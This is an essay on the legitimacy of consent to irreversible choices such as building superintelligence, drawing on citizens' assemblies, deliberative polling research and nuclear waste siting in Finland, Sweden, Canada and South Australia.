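James Fishkin, who ran America in One Room, defends mini-publics on different grounds. In his Deliberative Polls, a random sample answers a questionnaire, deliberates, and answers it again. Fishkin claims the later answers show what the whole public would think if everyone had the same time and information. The public's informed view of superintelligence would be well worth knowing, since most people have had little reason to study it.

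How much a sample can reveal depends on its size. In the Irish assembly, 52 of the 81 members who took a side supported access to abortion with no restriction as to reasons. Even if those 81 had been a random sample, sampling error would put support among an equally well-informed public between about 54% and 75%. That is enough to indicate a majority, but a 55–45 split among the same number of members would not have been. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation is based on members voting independently, and one persuasive speaker can move a dozen votes. Organisers could check by running several assemblies at once, with no contact between them, and comparing the results. This would be expensive for a local planning dispute, but the cost would be small compared with the stakes of a decision about superintelligence.

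Even a perfect estimate of what the public would think after deliberating would establish only hypothetical consent. Someone who would have agreed after five weekends of discussion has not agreed, and Dworkin's objection that an imagined agreement binds nobody applies here.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the most influential argument against binding assemblies. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) argues that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. The members may resemble the public when they arrive, but if discussion changes their opinions, they no longer resemble it on the question they are deciding, and outsiders can't know whether the same discussion would have persuaded them too. If discussion leaves the members' opinions unchanged, they have added little to an opinion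 poll. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* (Goldberg, 2021) quotes Lafont's prediction that many citizens will find that "the majority of the sample is not like them". If those citizens had to obey the assembly anyway, Lafont would call this blind deference.

Opinions inside and outside an assembly can differ a great deal. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the required 60%. By a second referendum in 2009, support had dropped to 39%. The members might have been right, but a binding vote would have imposed the new system on a province that was far less convinced.

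Defenders of binding assemblies accuse Lafont of a double standard, because she accepts that judges may strike down laws even though most citizens have no control over judges either. The comparison is only partly convincing, since courts usually apply a constitution that people can amend.

Another reply is that deference isn't blind if people choose whom to trust and how far. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational deference. A patient who relies on a pharmacist for information about side effects can still refuse the pills, but a citizen can't refuse a binding decision. An assembly could therefore be a trusted adviser, and Lafont doesn't object to mini-publics that alert the public to neglected issues or challenge majority opinion.

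Oregon has tried something close to this. Before some referendums, a panel of randomly selected voters studies the proposal and writes a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet. The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, a summary of research on these panels, reports that people were on average unsure about them or leaned towards distrust. Reading a panel's statement still improved their knowledge and swayed some votes, largely regardless of whether they trusted the panel. This is a problem for the idea of a trusted adviser, but it should reassure Lafont, since readers seem to have responded more to the information than to the panel's authority.

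The more ambitious reply is to put the assembly's proposal to a referendum. Landemore now imagines a legislature chosen by lot that would have to do this with its proposals. Her recent book also argues for doing without elected politicians, though Democracy Journal reports that she concedes this is partly a "provocation". A referendum returns the final say to the people Lafont worries about, but most of them will have spent a few hours on the question at best, which is the problem assemblies are meant to solve. The assembly's written reasons would then matter at least as much as its vote.

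### The mandate of elected legislatures

Elected legislatures already have a mandate to decide for others. Landa and Pevnick think they differ from assemblies chosen by lot mainly in that voters can judge their representatives at every election, which limits the damage a bad parliament can do before it is replaced. Citizens can criticise an assembly chosen by lot, but they have no formal way to hold its members to account. Landa and Pevnick would therefore leave decisions with elected bodies and use lotteries to inform them better.

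This argument is weaker for irreversible steps, because voters can punish the people responsible but a new parliament can't repair the damage. The prospect of punishment may still make politicians more careful, and members of an assembly have no such incentive. But politicians have a weak mandate when few candidates campaigned on the question. Landa and Pevnick accept that a single vote is a coarse way to control what representatives do on dozens of issues over several years, and that well-funded interests gain most from the freedom this gives representatives. AI companies have a lot of money and a lot at stake. The case for elected legislatures is therefore strongest when they take a public position on a specific step before an election.

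### Experts, facts and values

The Bryson Gillette poll found that many people would rather leave the decision to scientists. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued more generally that voters know too little and that political participation should be restricted. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to earlier proposals for rule by the knowledgeable because no identifiable group has shown the knowledge and virtue that such rulers would need. Rost (2026) discusses both views in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and adds David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Rost is writing about superintelligence in government, which he describes as the argument for rule by the knowledgeable taken to its extreme. If knowing the most gave AI researchers the right to decide for everyone, a superintelligence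 would later have a better claim than they did.

Lafont objects to rule by experts and rule by lottery for much the same reason. As *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains, rule by experts skips justifying a policy to the people who must live with it.

Experts are still indispensable for part of the decision. Suppose a step towards superintelligence has a probability *p* of going badly, and would bring a loss *L* if it did and a benefit *B* if it went well. On a simple expected-value calculation, the step is worth taking only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*). Specialists should estimate *p*, which is a question of fact, but how bad the loss would be compared with the benefit is largely a value judgement. Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit should accept a risk of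 up to 1%. For someone who thinks it would be 9,999 times as large, the limit is 0.01%. Two scientists who agree that the risk is 0.1% could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead without either making a scientific mistake.

The same division applies to a decision about releasing the weights of a powerful model:

| Question | Kind of question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help an amateur make a biological weapon? | Fact | Biologists and independent testers |
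| How much would medical research gain from open weights? | Fact, with wide uncertainty | Medical researchers |
| How sure must testers be before they call the model safe? | Value, though it looks technical | A public body, with expert advice |
| What chance of mass deaths would the gains justify? | Value | The public or its representatives |
| Is it fair to expose people who would gain little? | Value | The public or its representatives |

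Facts and values don't separate completely. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and eminent researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about it. Experts who must declare a system "safe" or "unsafe" also have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They would do better to publish a range of probabilities and explain their disagreements. An assembly could then consider how cautious to be when experts are divided. Ideally it would set the acceptable level of risk before seeing the estimates, so nobody could adjust the limit to get the answer they wanted.

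### Whether outsiders accept the result

Good arguments for an assembly's authority could still fail to convince anyone outside it. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people to react to imaginary decisions.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish adults about a basic income of €200 a week. They first asked each person's opinion, then described a decision that went the other way, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it came about. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had considered the question, whether it had agreed with the respondent, and whether parliament or a referendum had made the final decision. Their results imply the following average willingness to accept the decision, on a scale from 0 to 10:

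| Role of the assembly | Parliament decided | Referendum decided |
|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly opposed the respondent's view, and the decision followed its advice | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Assembly supported the respondent's view, but the decision went against its advice | 5.6 | 7.0 |

On average, a referendum raised acceptance by about 1.2 points. An assembly raised it by 0.6 points if the final decision followed its advice, and had no detectable effect if the decision went against it. Ratings of fairness followed a similar pattern, although even an overruled assembly made the process seem slightly fairer. The assembly's effect came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, who are presumably the hardest for a government to persuade.

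In a Belgian experiment, people accepted a government's decision less when it ignored a citizens' assembly than when it had not consulted one. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, showed 3,102 people in Flanders mock newspaper articles about how to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without them. Compared with not asking the citizens, following their advice in full raised acceptance by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Ignoring it lowered acceptance by 0.53 points and trust in the government by about a quarter of a point.

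Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to leave people slightly less satisfied than having no assembly at all. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics in which about half had only some of their recommendations carried out.

The Belgian respondents also cared about what the government chose. Ignoring the assembly did not significantly reduce acceptance among people who liked the measures the government adopted, though they still rated the process as less fair. None of the articles gave the government's reasons for rejecting the advice, and a good explanation might have softened the reaction.

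People seem to prefer assemblies that advise politicians to assemblies that make binding decisions. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an experiment in which 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland chose between pairs of imaginary mini-publics. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a binding mini-public than an advisory one. Adding a referendum after the recommendation made no clear difference. People also preferred larger groups, clear majorities and results that matched their own opinions. Even those who distrusted politicians and trusted their fellow citizens did not really favour binding power. But 4.1 points is a fairly small penalty, so the paper's description of the public as "very reluctant" seems too strong.

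The blog post *How minipublics can help democracy*, by Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, reports that outsiders support a mini-public more when they see its members as people like themselves. Lafont would say that this same feeling may mislead outsiders once the members have changed their minds. Outsiders' support is also evidence only of perceived legitimacy. The experiments dealt with welfare and transport, where a later government could reverse a decision. People might care much more about who made a permanent one.

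### Authority for an irreversible choice

People who lose an ordinary vote accept the result partly because they may win the next one, as the political scientist Adam Przeworski has argued. An irreversible step removes that hope, so the losers need a stronger reason to accept it than careful study by 99 strangers. An assembly alone could not legitimately approve such a step. Its claim to authority would be much stronger if it worked out the conditions, published its reasons and then put the exact proposal to a vote of everyone the decision would bind. A bare majority seems too little for a choice nobody can revisit, so the vote should have a higher threshold, as British Columbia's referendum did.

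A decision to wait needs less authority than a decision to proceed, because voters can reconsider it, although delay may also lead to deaths. So an assembly could reasonably have the power to delay an irreversible step until a public vote, but it should not have the power to approve the step.

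## How nuclear waste sites are chosen by consent

A sealed nuclear waste repository is about as permanent as anything people build. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but far more dangerous elements build up in it during a few years in a reactor. Some of these decay fairly quickly. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so about a thousandth of it is left after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and roughly 6% of it remains after 100,000 years. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports, citing Posiva, the company that built Finland's repository, that spent fuel is by then about as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from. This comparison is the usual reason for planning over 100,000 years, though the fuel doesn't become harmless at that point. Engineers could in principle dig the fuel up again,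 but that gets harder as they fill and seal the tunnels.

Nuclear waste already exists, whether or not anyone accepts a repository. Power companies store it, mostly in pools and casks beside their reactors, where somebody has to guard and maintain it. The Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository* describes this storage as safe for now but not sustainable for the whole time the fuel must be contained. Supporters of a repository can therefore appeal to a duty to clean up. An AI developer can't make this argument for superintelligence, because nobody faces its risks until someone builds it.

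### The stages of siting

In Finland, Sweden and Canada, the companies that produced the waste also look for the site. Two Finnish power companies own Posiva, the Swedish reactor owners have a company called SKB, and Canada's nuclear electricity producers set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) under a law of 2002. A state regulator judges whether their plans are safe. The process usually goes like this:

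1. The government settles on a method. Canada's did so in 2007, after three years of discussions with Indigenous peoples and the public.
2. The developer invites communities to volunteer, or finds promising rock and approaches the people who live there.
3. Geologists study maps and existing data, and later drill. Other researchers look at the likely effects on jobs, housing and roads.
4. The developer and the community negotiate benefits, such as annual payments.
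5. The community decides, through its council, a vote of residents or both.
6. The national government decides whether the project should go ahead. In Finland, parliament has to agree as well.
7. The regulator examines the detailed design, and the developer obtains licences to build and then to operate.

Communities can usually drop out during the studies. Their consent becomes final when they lose their last chance to refuse, which happens at different stages in the three countries.

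| | Finland: Eurajoki | Sweden: Östhammar | Canada: Ignace and Wabigoon Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search began | 1983 | 1977; call for volunteers in 1992 | 2010 |
| Local decision | January 2000: council 20–7 | October 2020: council 38–7 | July 2024: Ignace council unanimous, after residents voted 495–133; November 2024: Wabigoon Lake members voted yes |
| National approval | Government, December 2000; parliament, May 2001, 159–3 | Government, January 2022 | Not yet |
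| Construction | From 2004 | From January 2025 | Expected from 2033 |
| Operating licence | 22 October 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| When local consent became final | Before the detailed safety review | After the main safety review | Ignace: before the formal safety review; Wabigoon Lake: not yet, by its own account |

### Finland

Finland began searching for a nuclear waste site in 1983, and within a decade the government had considered four locations, according to *The thorny social problem of permanent nuclear waste storage* (Gaffney, 2024). One was Eurajoki, a rural municipality of about 9,000 people on the west coast. It had hosted reactors on the island of Olkiluoto since the late 1970s.

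Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives a host municipality a veto. A developer first needs a decision in principle, in which the government finds that the project is "in the overall interest of society", according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000). The government can't make a positive decision unless the municipality supports the project, as the regulator STUK explains in *Before construction of nuclear facility*. The rule also covers reactors. A company that wanted to build one at Pyhäjoki needed the council's approval and got it by 16 votes to 5, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish municipality favours Fennovoima plant*.

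Posiva applied in May 1999, and Eurajoki's council approved the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*. There was no local referendum. A working party of municipal and company representatives had met 21 times over the previous two years, but researchers couldn't read its minutes until a court ruling in 2006. People in Eurajoki therefore had an elected council with a real veto, but they couldn't see much of the bargaining before the vote.

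Finland's government approved the waste site in December 2000. Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stepwise Decision Making in Finland for the Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* reported a vote of 159 to 3, with one abstention and 37 members absent.

By then Eurajoki had passed up its only chance to veto the project, although Posiva didn't start excavating until 2004. STUK had made only a preliminary safety assessment, since the detailed one comes at the licensing stage. If the rock had turned out to be full of cracks, STUK or the government could have stopped the project, but the municipality could not. Eurajoki was, in effect, trusting the regulator to handle whatever Posiva later found.

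The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, more than 26 years after the council's vote. The ministry had originally asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK didn't publish its assessment until August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still can't bury any fuel until it finishes its commissioning tests and STUK verifies them and inspects the facility. Posiva has not given a start date.

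The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which will fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to keep burying them until the 2120s, although it applied for a licence only until 2070. It must send STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years. Later authorities will therefore have several chances to slow or stop disposal, but by then much of the fuel will be underground.

Finnish consent also covers only a specified amount of waste. When Posiva wanted a larger repository for fuel from another planned reactor at Olkiluoto, it needed a separate decision in principle, which again required the municipality's support. Parliament approved this in 2010 by 159 votes to 35, according to Finland Abroad's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*. Opposition had probably grown from 3 votes to 35 because the extension was openly tied to new reactors, and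 someone can reasonably agree to clean up existing waste without wanting to make room for more. Gaffney reports that the Green Party and Greenpeace had always worried more about new plants than about disposal.

Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* describes a draft law that would let the cabinet approve later nuclear projects without a vote in parliament.

### Sweden

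At first, the Swedish nuclear industry looked for suitable rock rather than communities willing to host a waste site. From 1977 it drilled at about ten places, and residents organised against the drilling. At Kynnefjäll, near the west coast, they kept watch from a hut for almost 20 years so that no drilling rig could arrive unnoticed. At Almunge, near Uppsala, police removed protesters in 1985.

In 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wrote to every municipality in the country, asking for volunteers for a feasibility study that involved no drilling. Two thinly populated northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, volunteered. Storuman voted against any further investigation by 71% to 28% in a 1995 referendum, and Malå did the same by 54% to 44% in 1997. The referendums were only advisory, but SKB left both places. It lost several years, but other municipalities could see that it would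 accept a refusal.

SKB then turned to municipalities with nuclear plants and to some of their neighbours. Varberg, home of the Ringhals plant, declined even a feasibility study, and the council of Tierp, next to Östhammar, later refused to allow drilling. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both have nuclear plants, allowed it. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark in Östhammar, mainly because the rock there is dry and has few fractures.

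A few months before that choice, SKB and its owners had promised the two municipalities investments worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to whichever municipality SKB rejected, on the reasoning that the other would get the jobs. Neither council therefore had to fear ending up with nothing if the geologists preferred the other site.

Swedish municipalities also have a veto, but it is weaker than Finland's because the government can override it if a facility is exceptionally important to the nation and no other site is more suitable. No government has done so for a repository.

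The main difference from Finland is that Östhammar's council voted much later. SKB applied to build the repository in 2011. In January 2018, the radiation safety regulator advised the government to approve it, but the environmental court advised against approval unless SKB could produce better evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. Östhammar had planned a referendum for that March, but cancelled it. SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and in October 2020 the council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7. The government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

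Residents can fairly complain that they never got their referendum. But the councillors knew where the experts disagreed, and they had money from a national waste fund to pay for their own advice. The Swedish order seems better than the Finnish one for informed consent. It is also slower and riskier for the developer, since a council can refuse after decades of spending.

### Canada

NWMO began its search in 2010 and promised to build only where it found "informed and willing" hosts, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*. By the end of 2012, 22 communities had expressed interest. NWMO eventually narrowed the list to two areas in Ontario. In each, a municipality and an Indigenous nation would decide separately. The first area had South Bruce, a farming municipality near the country's largest nuclear plant, and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation.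 The second had the small town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, which are on either side of a rock formation called the Revell site.

South Bruce voted to host the nuclear waste site in October 2024, with 51.2% in favour and a margin of 78 votes, according to CKNX News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024). The Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the question that November when NWMO chose the Revell site instead. As a result, no one had to settle whether a 78-vote margin was enough for a permanent decision.

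#### Ignace's contract

Ignace's result was clearer. The Township of Ignace (2024) announced that 640 residents cast ballots, with 495 in favour, 133 against and 12 abstaining. The council then voted unanimously on 10 July to declare the town willing to host the site. About 1,035 people had been eligible, so just under half of them voted yes. Most governments take office with support from a smaller share of eligible voters, but voters can replace them a few years later.

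The council signed a contract with NWMO in March, before the residents voted. The Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement* promised the town C$5 million if it refused. If the town agreed and NWMO built elsewhere, it would get C$8 million. If NWMO chose the site, the town would get about C$170 million in 2025 dollars over the life of the project, plus up to C$10 million for local priorities such as housing. Paying a community that says no is unusual, and it makes refusal easier. Still, the difference between C$5 million and C$170 million is large for a town with about a thousand voters.

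Under the contract, the township also "consents and agrees to host the Project" once the council has declared itself willing. The township must then support NWMO's applications. It may not state publicly that it doesn't support the project, or back a resident or another municipality who argues that NWMO should be refused a licence. It may still give regulators truthful criticism of particular aspects of the project.

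The exit clauses let NWMO abandon the site later but give the town no right to withdraw. The contract runs until the end of monitoring, which NWMO expects in 2174. Regulators can still reject the project, so Ignace's consent doesn't guarantee a repository. But the 2024 council largely signed away the power of later councils to oppose the project, even if voters elect them to do so.

NWMO can even enlarge the project by adding fuel from reactors that the original plan did not cover. It must first notify Ignace and consider the town's comments, but it doesn't need the town's agreement, and Ignace promised in advance to support such changes. In Finland, a similar extension gave the host municipality a new veto.

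#### Wabigoon Lake's conditional yes

Wabigoon Lake's members voted the same November. NWMO announced the result under the headline *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024). Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) was more careful, writing that its yes "does not signify approval of the project" but a willingness to begin the detailed environmental and technical assessments. The chief did not disclose the exact result at the time. Arts Incubator, drawing on NWMO's later project description, reports that 87.4% of the members who took part voted yes.

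Wabigoon Lake is also running its own approval process, based on Anishinaabe law and its authority over its territory, according to ReNew Canada's *NWMO submits Initial Project Description for Canada’s deep geological repository*. Of these hosts, it has come closest to consenting one stage at a time, because its members can learn from the assessments before they commit.

It is unclear whether the federal government would have to respect a later refusal. On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Kebaowek First Nation, which had challenged another nuclear waste facility in Ontario. Nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) explains that the court held that Canada's law on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples guides future legislation but doesn't build the declaration's standard of "free, prior, and informed consent" into existing laws. Wabigoon Lake may therefore depend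 more on NWMO's promise to have willing hosts than on a legal veto. Wabigoon Lake may also have contractual rights, but its agreement with NWMO is secret.

### The dispute over "national interest" status

On 24 June 2026 the Canadian government began considering whether to list the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act. Listing is meant to speed up approval (Prokopchuk, *National interest in nuclear site gets mixed reaction*, 2026). NWMO said that listing would not weaken oversight, but *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository a Betrayal* (2026), by the campaign group We the Nuclear Free North, argues that it would guarantee approval even without evidence that the project is safe.

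The government's explanation partly supports the campaigners. A spokesperson for its Major Projects Office said that, once the project was listed, the office would coordinate a review to develop conditions that would avoid or reduce the project's effects. Such a review could still be strict. But Wabigoon Lake voted to enter assessments of whether the site is safe and suitable. If listing settled in advance that the repository would go ahead, the government would be relying on consent that the nation says it hasn't given.

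Dryden, a larger town on the other side of the Revell site from Ignace, also opposes the listing. Its council announced on 14 October that it would ask the government to refuse, but did not say that it opposed the repository. The mayor, Jack Harrison, complained that NWMO had not dealt adequately with the effects on Dryden, which provides services for much of the region. In its own assessments, NWMO expects "significant socioeconomic effects" there, yet the town has no hosting agreement, and faster approval would leave it less time to get one.

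The government has made no decision. It moved the deadline for public comments from 26 October to 15 January 2027, and opponents say it had already received over 1,000 comments, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged*. Residents near the site have urged people across Canada to respond. Melgund Recreation's *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (2026) argues that the waste is a national responsibility and that the assessment needs time and independence. Under the existing timetable, NWMO expects public hearings in 2029, a first licence in 2030 and construction from 2033, according to its *Regulatory process*.

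A supporter of listing could reply that the hosts have had 14 years to think and that the fuel is still in temporary storage. That would be a good argument for hiring more reviewers, but a weaker one for changing the procedure after people have voted, since the voters presumably took the planned review into account.

### What produced agreement

The simplest explanation for the Finnish and Swedish results is that people in Eurajoki and Östhammar already lived beside reactors. Jalonen (2014) lists familiarity with nuclear facilities among the reasons for Eurajoki's decision, along with the facilities' past benefits, established trust in them and the prospect of jobs. He adds that the Green Party had never existed there.

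Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Varberg had a nuclear plant and refused. South Bruce is about 35 miles from one and agreed by 78 votes, while Ignace, which has none, agreed by almost four to one. Distance is one likely reason for the wider margin in Ignace. The South Bruce site was on local farmland, whereas the Revell site is 43 kilometres from Ignace, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project*. Ignace also had more to gain. Its mining industry had declined, young people were leaving, and Jodie Defeo, a council member, told Gaffney that there was no money for ageing infrastructure.

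Economic need doesn't fully explain which towns agreed either. Storuman and Malå were remote and could have used the jobs, but both refused. Each town that agreed had several favourable conditions at once, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Trust in the authorities probably mattered a good deal. Eurajoki's mayor, Vesa Lakaniemi, credited Posiva's safety record and the Finnish habit of trusting public institutions. But trust partly comes from familiarity, since people who have lived safely beside a reactor for 20 years have good reason to trust its regulator.

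The effect of a veto is even harder to measure, because developers who know that a community can refuse tend to avoid places that probably would. Much of the agreement in Sweden came from finding willing communities. After Storuman refused, SKB looked for another town. This is a good way to obtain consent when there are many possible sites and only one has to agree. It would not work for a decision about superintelligence that affects everyone, because there is no other public to ask.

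Deciding in stages also helped because agreeing to a desk study is much easier than agreeing to a repository. Residents had years to ask questions and see how the developer behaved. But the developer could also become the town's main benefactor in that time, and only a refusal late in the process would show that residents still felt free to say no.

### What critics object to

Eurajoki receives about €20 million a year in taxes from its nuclear facilities, almost half of its revenue, according to Gaffney. Its council could legally have rejected the repository in 2000, but a town that relies on one industry has a strong reason not to oppose it. In Canada, the dependence began before the vote. By mid-2024, NWMO had spent almost $14 million in Ignace and more than $9 million in South Bruce, including on fire engines, scholarships and some municipal salaries. It also paid for Defeo to visit Olkiluoto,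 and she returned a supporter.

Michelle Stein, who farms in South Bruce, told Gaffney that the NWMO had promised not to enter an unwilling community, "but they're certainly pushing us to be willing". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said a cynic would conclude that "every community has its price".

The timing of payments can look bad even when nobody is buying votes. NWOnewswatch's *NWMO makes ‘milestone payment’ to First Nation* reports that members of Wabigoon Lake qualified for a post-referendum payment only if they had belonged to the nation between 14 October and 16 November 2024, the day voting closed. The payment form didn't ask how anyone had voted, but without a published agreement, outsiders can't tell what members had been led to expect.

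Payment can also be fair, because people who take on a risk for a whole country deserve something in return. It would be odd to deny them that just to keep their motives pure. South Bruce's mayor, Mark Goetz, argued that his town had benefited from cheap nuclear power and shouldn't leave the waste to later generations. The stronger complaint is that the developer controls the money, the information and the timetable. Sweden's waste fund partly addresses this by paying for municipalities to hire independent advisers.

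In *Shallow Depths*, Tanguay (2025) criticises Canada's model more broadly, arguing that NWMO uses consent to "manage and generate legitimacy" and that the search sets neighbouring communities against one another in a strategy of "divide and conquer". Much of her fieldwork was at Chalk River, the site of the facility that Kebaowek challenged, where the developer did not have to find a willing host. She reasonably asks why one kind of radioactive waste requires local consent and another doesn't. It is harder to show that the division is a deliberate strategy, because any search that lets communities say yes or no will divide people.

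Her point about neighbours is hard to answer for the Revell site. Dryden is about as close to the site as Ignace, but only Ignace had a vote. Tanguay's map places the site at Borups Corners, an unincorporated community with no municipal council to agree or refuse. Trucks would carry waste about 1,000 miles along the Trans-Canada Highway, through places such as Thunder Bay. Many First Nations and municipalities in the region object to the transport, although NWMO points out that Canada has never had a transport accident involving nuclear waste.

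Even within a host community, the people who decide may not represent everyone affected. A 2008 postal survey in Eurajoki found that men and better-off residents were more likely to accept the repository, and women and poorer residents to reject it. A council majority of 20 to 7 may not reflect such differences.

If every town along the route had a veto, NWMO would probably never find a site. A more workable rule would give the veto only to the communities nearest the repository, regardless of municipal boundaries, and give those further away enforceable agreements on safety, services and compensation. Dryden is asking for little more than such an agreement.

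## When communities refuse or consent breaks down

The refusals of Storuman and Malå only delayed Sweden's repository, but others have ended programmes. The refusal most relevant to AI came from South Australia in 2016, when the state government asked a citizens' jury whether to bury other countries' nuclear waste. Finland, Sweden and Canada had spent fuel of their own to dispose of, but South Australia has no nuclear power stations. It would have taken on a permanent risk by choice, in return for money, which is closer to the position of a country deciding whether to allow superintelligence.

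### South Australia's question

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, suggested that importing nuclear waste could earn South Australia A$100 billion more than it cost. The premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the public to consider the idea before the government decided. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian research group, designed a consultation that began with a jury of 52 randomly selected people, who chose which parts of the commission's report the state should discuss. Officials then held over 200 public sessions, according to World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*.

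A second jury met in Adelaide for six days over three weekends in October and November. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* gives its size as 350, while *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, by newDemocracy's research director, Carson (2017), counts 328. The jurors had to say under what circumstances, "if any", the state could "pursue the opportunity" of taking foreign waste.

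The word "opportunity" presented the proposal favourably, and asking about circumstances encouraged jurors to list conditions, but "if any" allowed them to refuse. On 6 November about two-thirds of the jurors answered that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances. In their report, they questioned the commission's financial forecasts and the government's ability to run such a project, and pointed out that Aboriginal people had not consented.

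### Complaints about the jury

The political scientist Haydon Manning gave evidence to the jury and wanted the state to study the plan further. In *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016), he objected most strongly to the choice of witnesses, which the organisers had left to the jurors. After the first day, jurors took home short biographies of 160 candidates. A group of 12 organisations had selected the names, and by Manning's count five of them opposed the plan and only a couple supported it. Late on the second day, the organisers added 40 names that jurors had suggested, without biographies, and gave each juror five stickers to vote with.

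This vote produced no economist who could explain the commission's forecast, so the organisers tried to restore some balance by inviting Mike Young, who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on the modelling. Young got 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 minutes over the day. He later called the jury "the most biased process I have ever seen".

Manning also suspects that people who hate nuclear power were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson disagrees, estimating that about 5% of jurors arrived with strong views, roughly what one would expect in the wider population. But she describes a faction that formed in the later stages, whose members put red dots on their name tags to signal "no". The organisers noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated.

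The government allowed six months for the whole consultation, and Carson thinks two years would have been right. Because the jury met on both days of each weekend, members had little time to read between sessions. Sessions also ran late on the second-last day, leaving less time to draft the report.

These faults make the size of the majority unreliable. A tie would have required about 55 of the 328 jurors to change sides. That is far more than a 5% core of activists, but a lopsided set of witnesses could conceivably have persuaded that many. Carson says that, with hindsight, newDemocracy should have run seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people and then brought them together. If most of the seven had independently leaned against the plan, it would have been much harder to blame the result on one faction or one bad panel of witnesses.

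### Distrust of the sponsor

Carson's account of the jurors' distrust is more revealing than the dispute over witnesses. Her foundation had advised the government to ask open questions and avoid selling a particular outcome, but much of the material officials distributed did the opposite. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as "proof" that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers mostly explained how the royal commission had worked, but people wanted to know what the state would build. By the time Weatherill came to reassure the jurors, they already had evidence against him in the officials' printed material.

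The government's enthusiasm therefore damaged its own case. Letting jurors choose the witnesses may have eased the suspicion that officials were steering them, but it made the testimony less balanced. A better rule would let supporters and opponents name equal numbers of witnesses and jurors add a few more. Members of an assembly on superintelligence would have similar reasons for suspicion if an AI company or a government hoping for economic growth sponsored it, so someone with no stake in the answer should write the briefings and control the funds.

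### How the plan ended

The jury's verdict was only advice, and it took effect through party politics. Within a week, the Liberal opposition leader, Steven Marshall, came out against the plan. Nigel McBride, who led the state's business lobby and had been the plan's strongest advocate, told InDaily (*DUMPED*, 2016), "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." The anti-nuclear group WISE International reports that neither the Liberals nor another party, the Nick Xenophon Team, had opposed importing waste before the jury met.

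On 14 November Premier Weatherill proposed a statewide referendum, with a veto for any Aboriginal community whose land the project would affect. Mark Parnell, a Greens member, complained that Weatherill had previously opposed a referendum, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2017). A referendum would have required legislation, and the parties whose votes Weatherill needed opposed it. He gave up the plan in June 2017, and The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017) reported that there would be no referendum even if his party won the next election. He told InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this* that he did not regret having used the jury.

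Weatherill announced the referendum only after the jury had said no, so it looked like a second chance for the government. It would have been much fairer to promise, before the jury met, to hold a referendum whatever the jury recommended.

### Yucca Mountain

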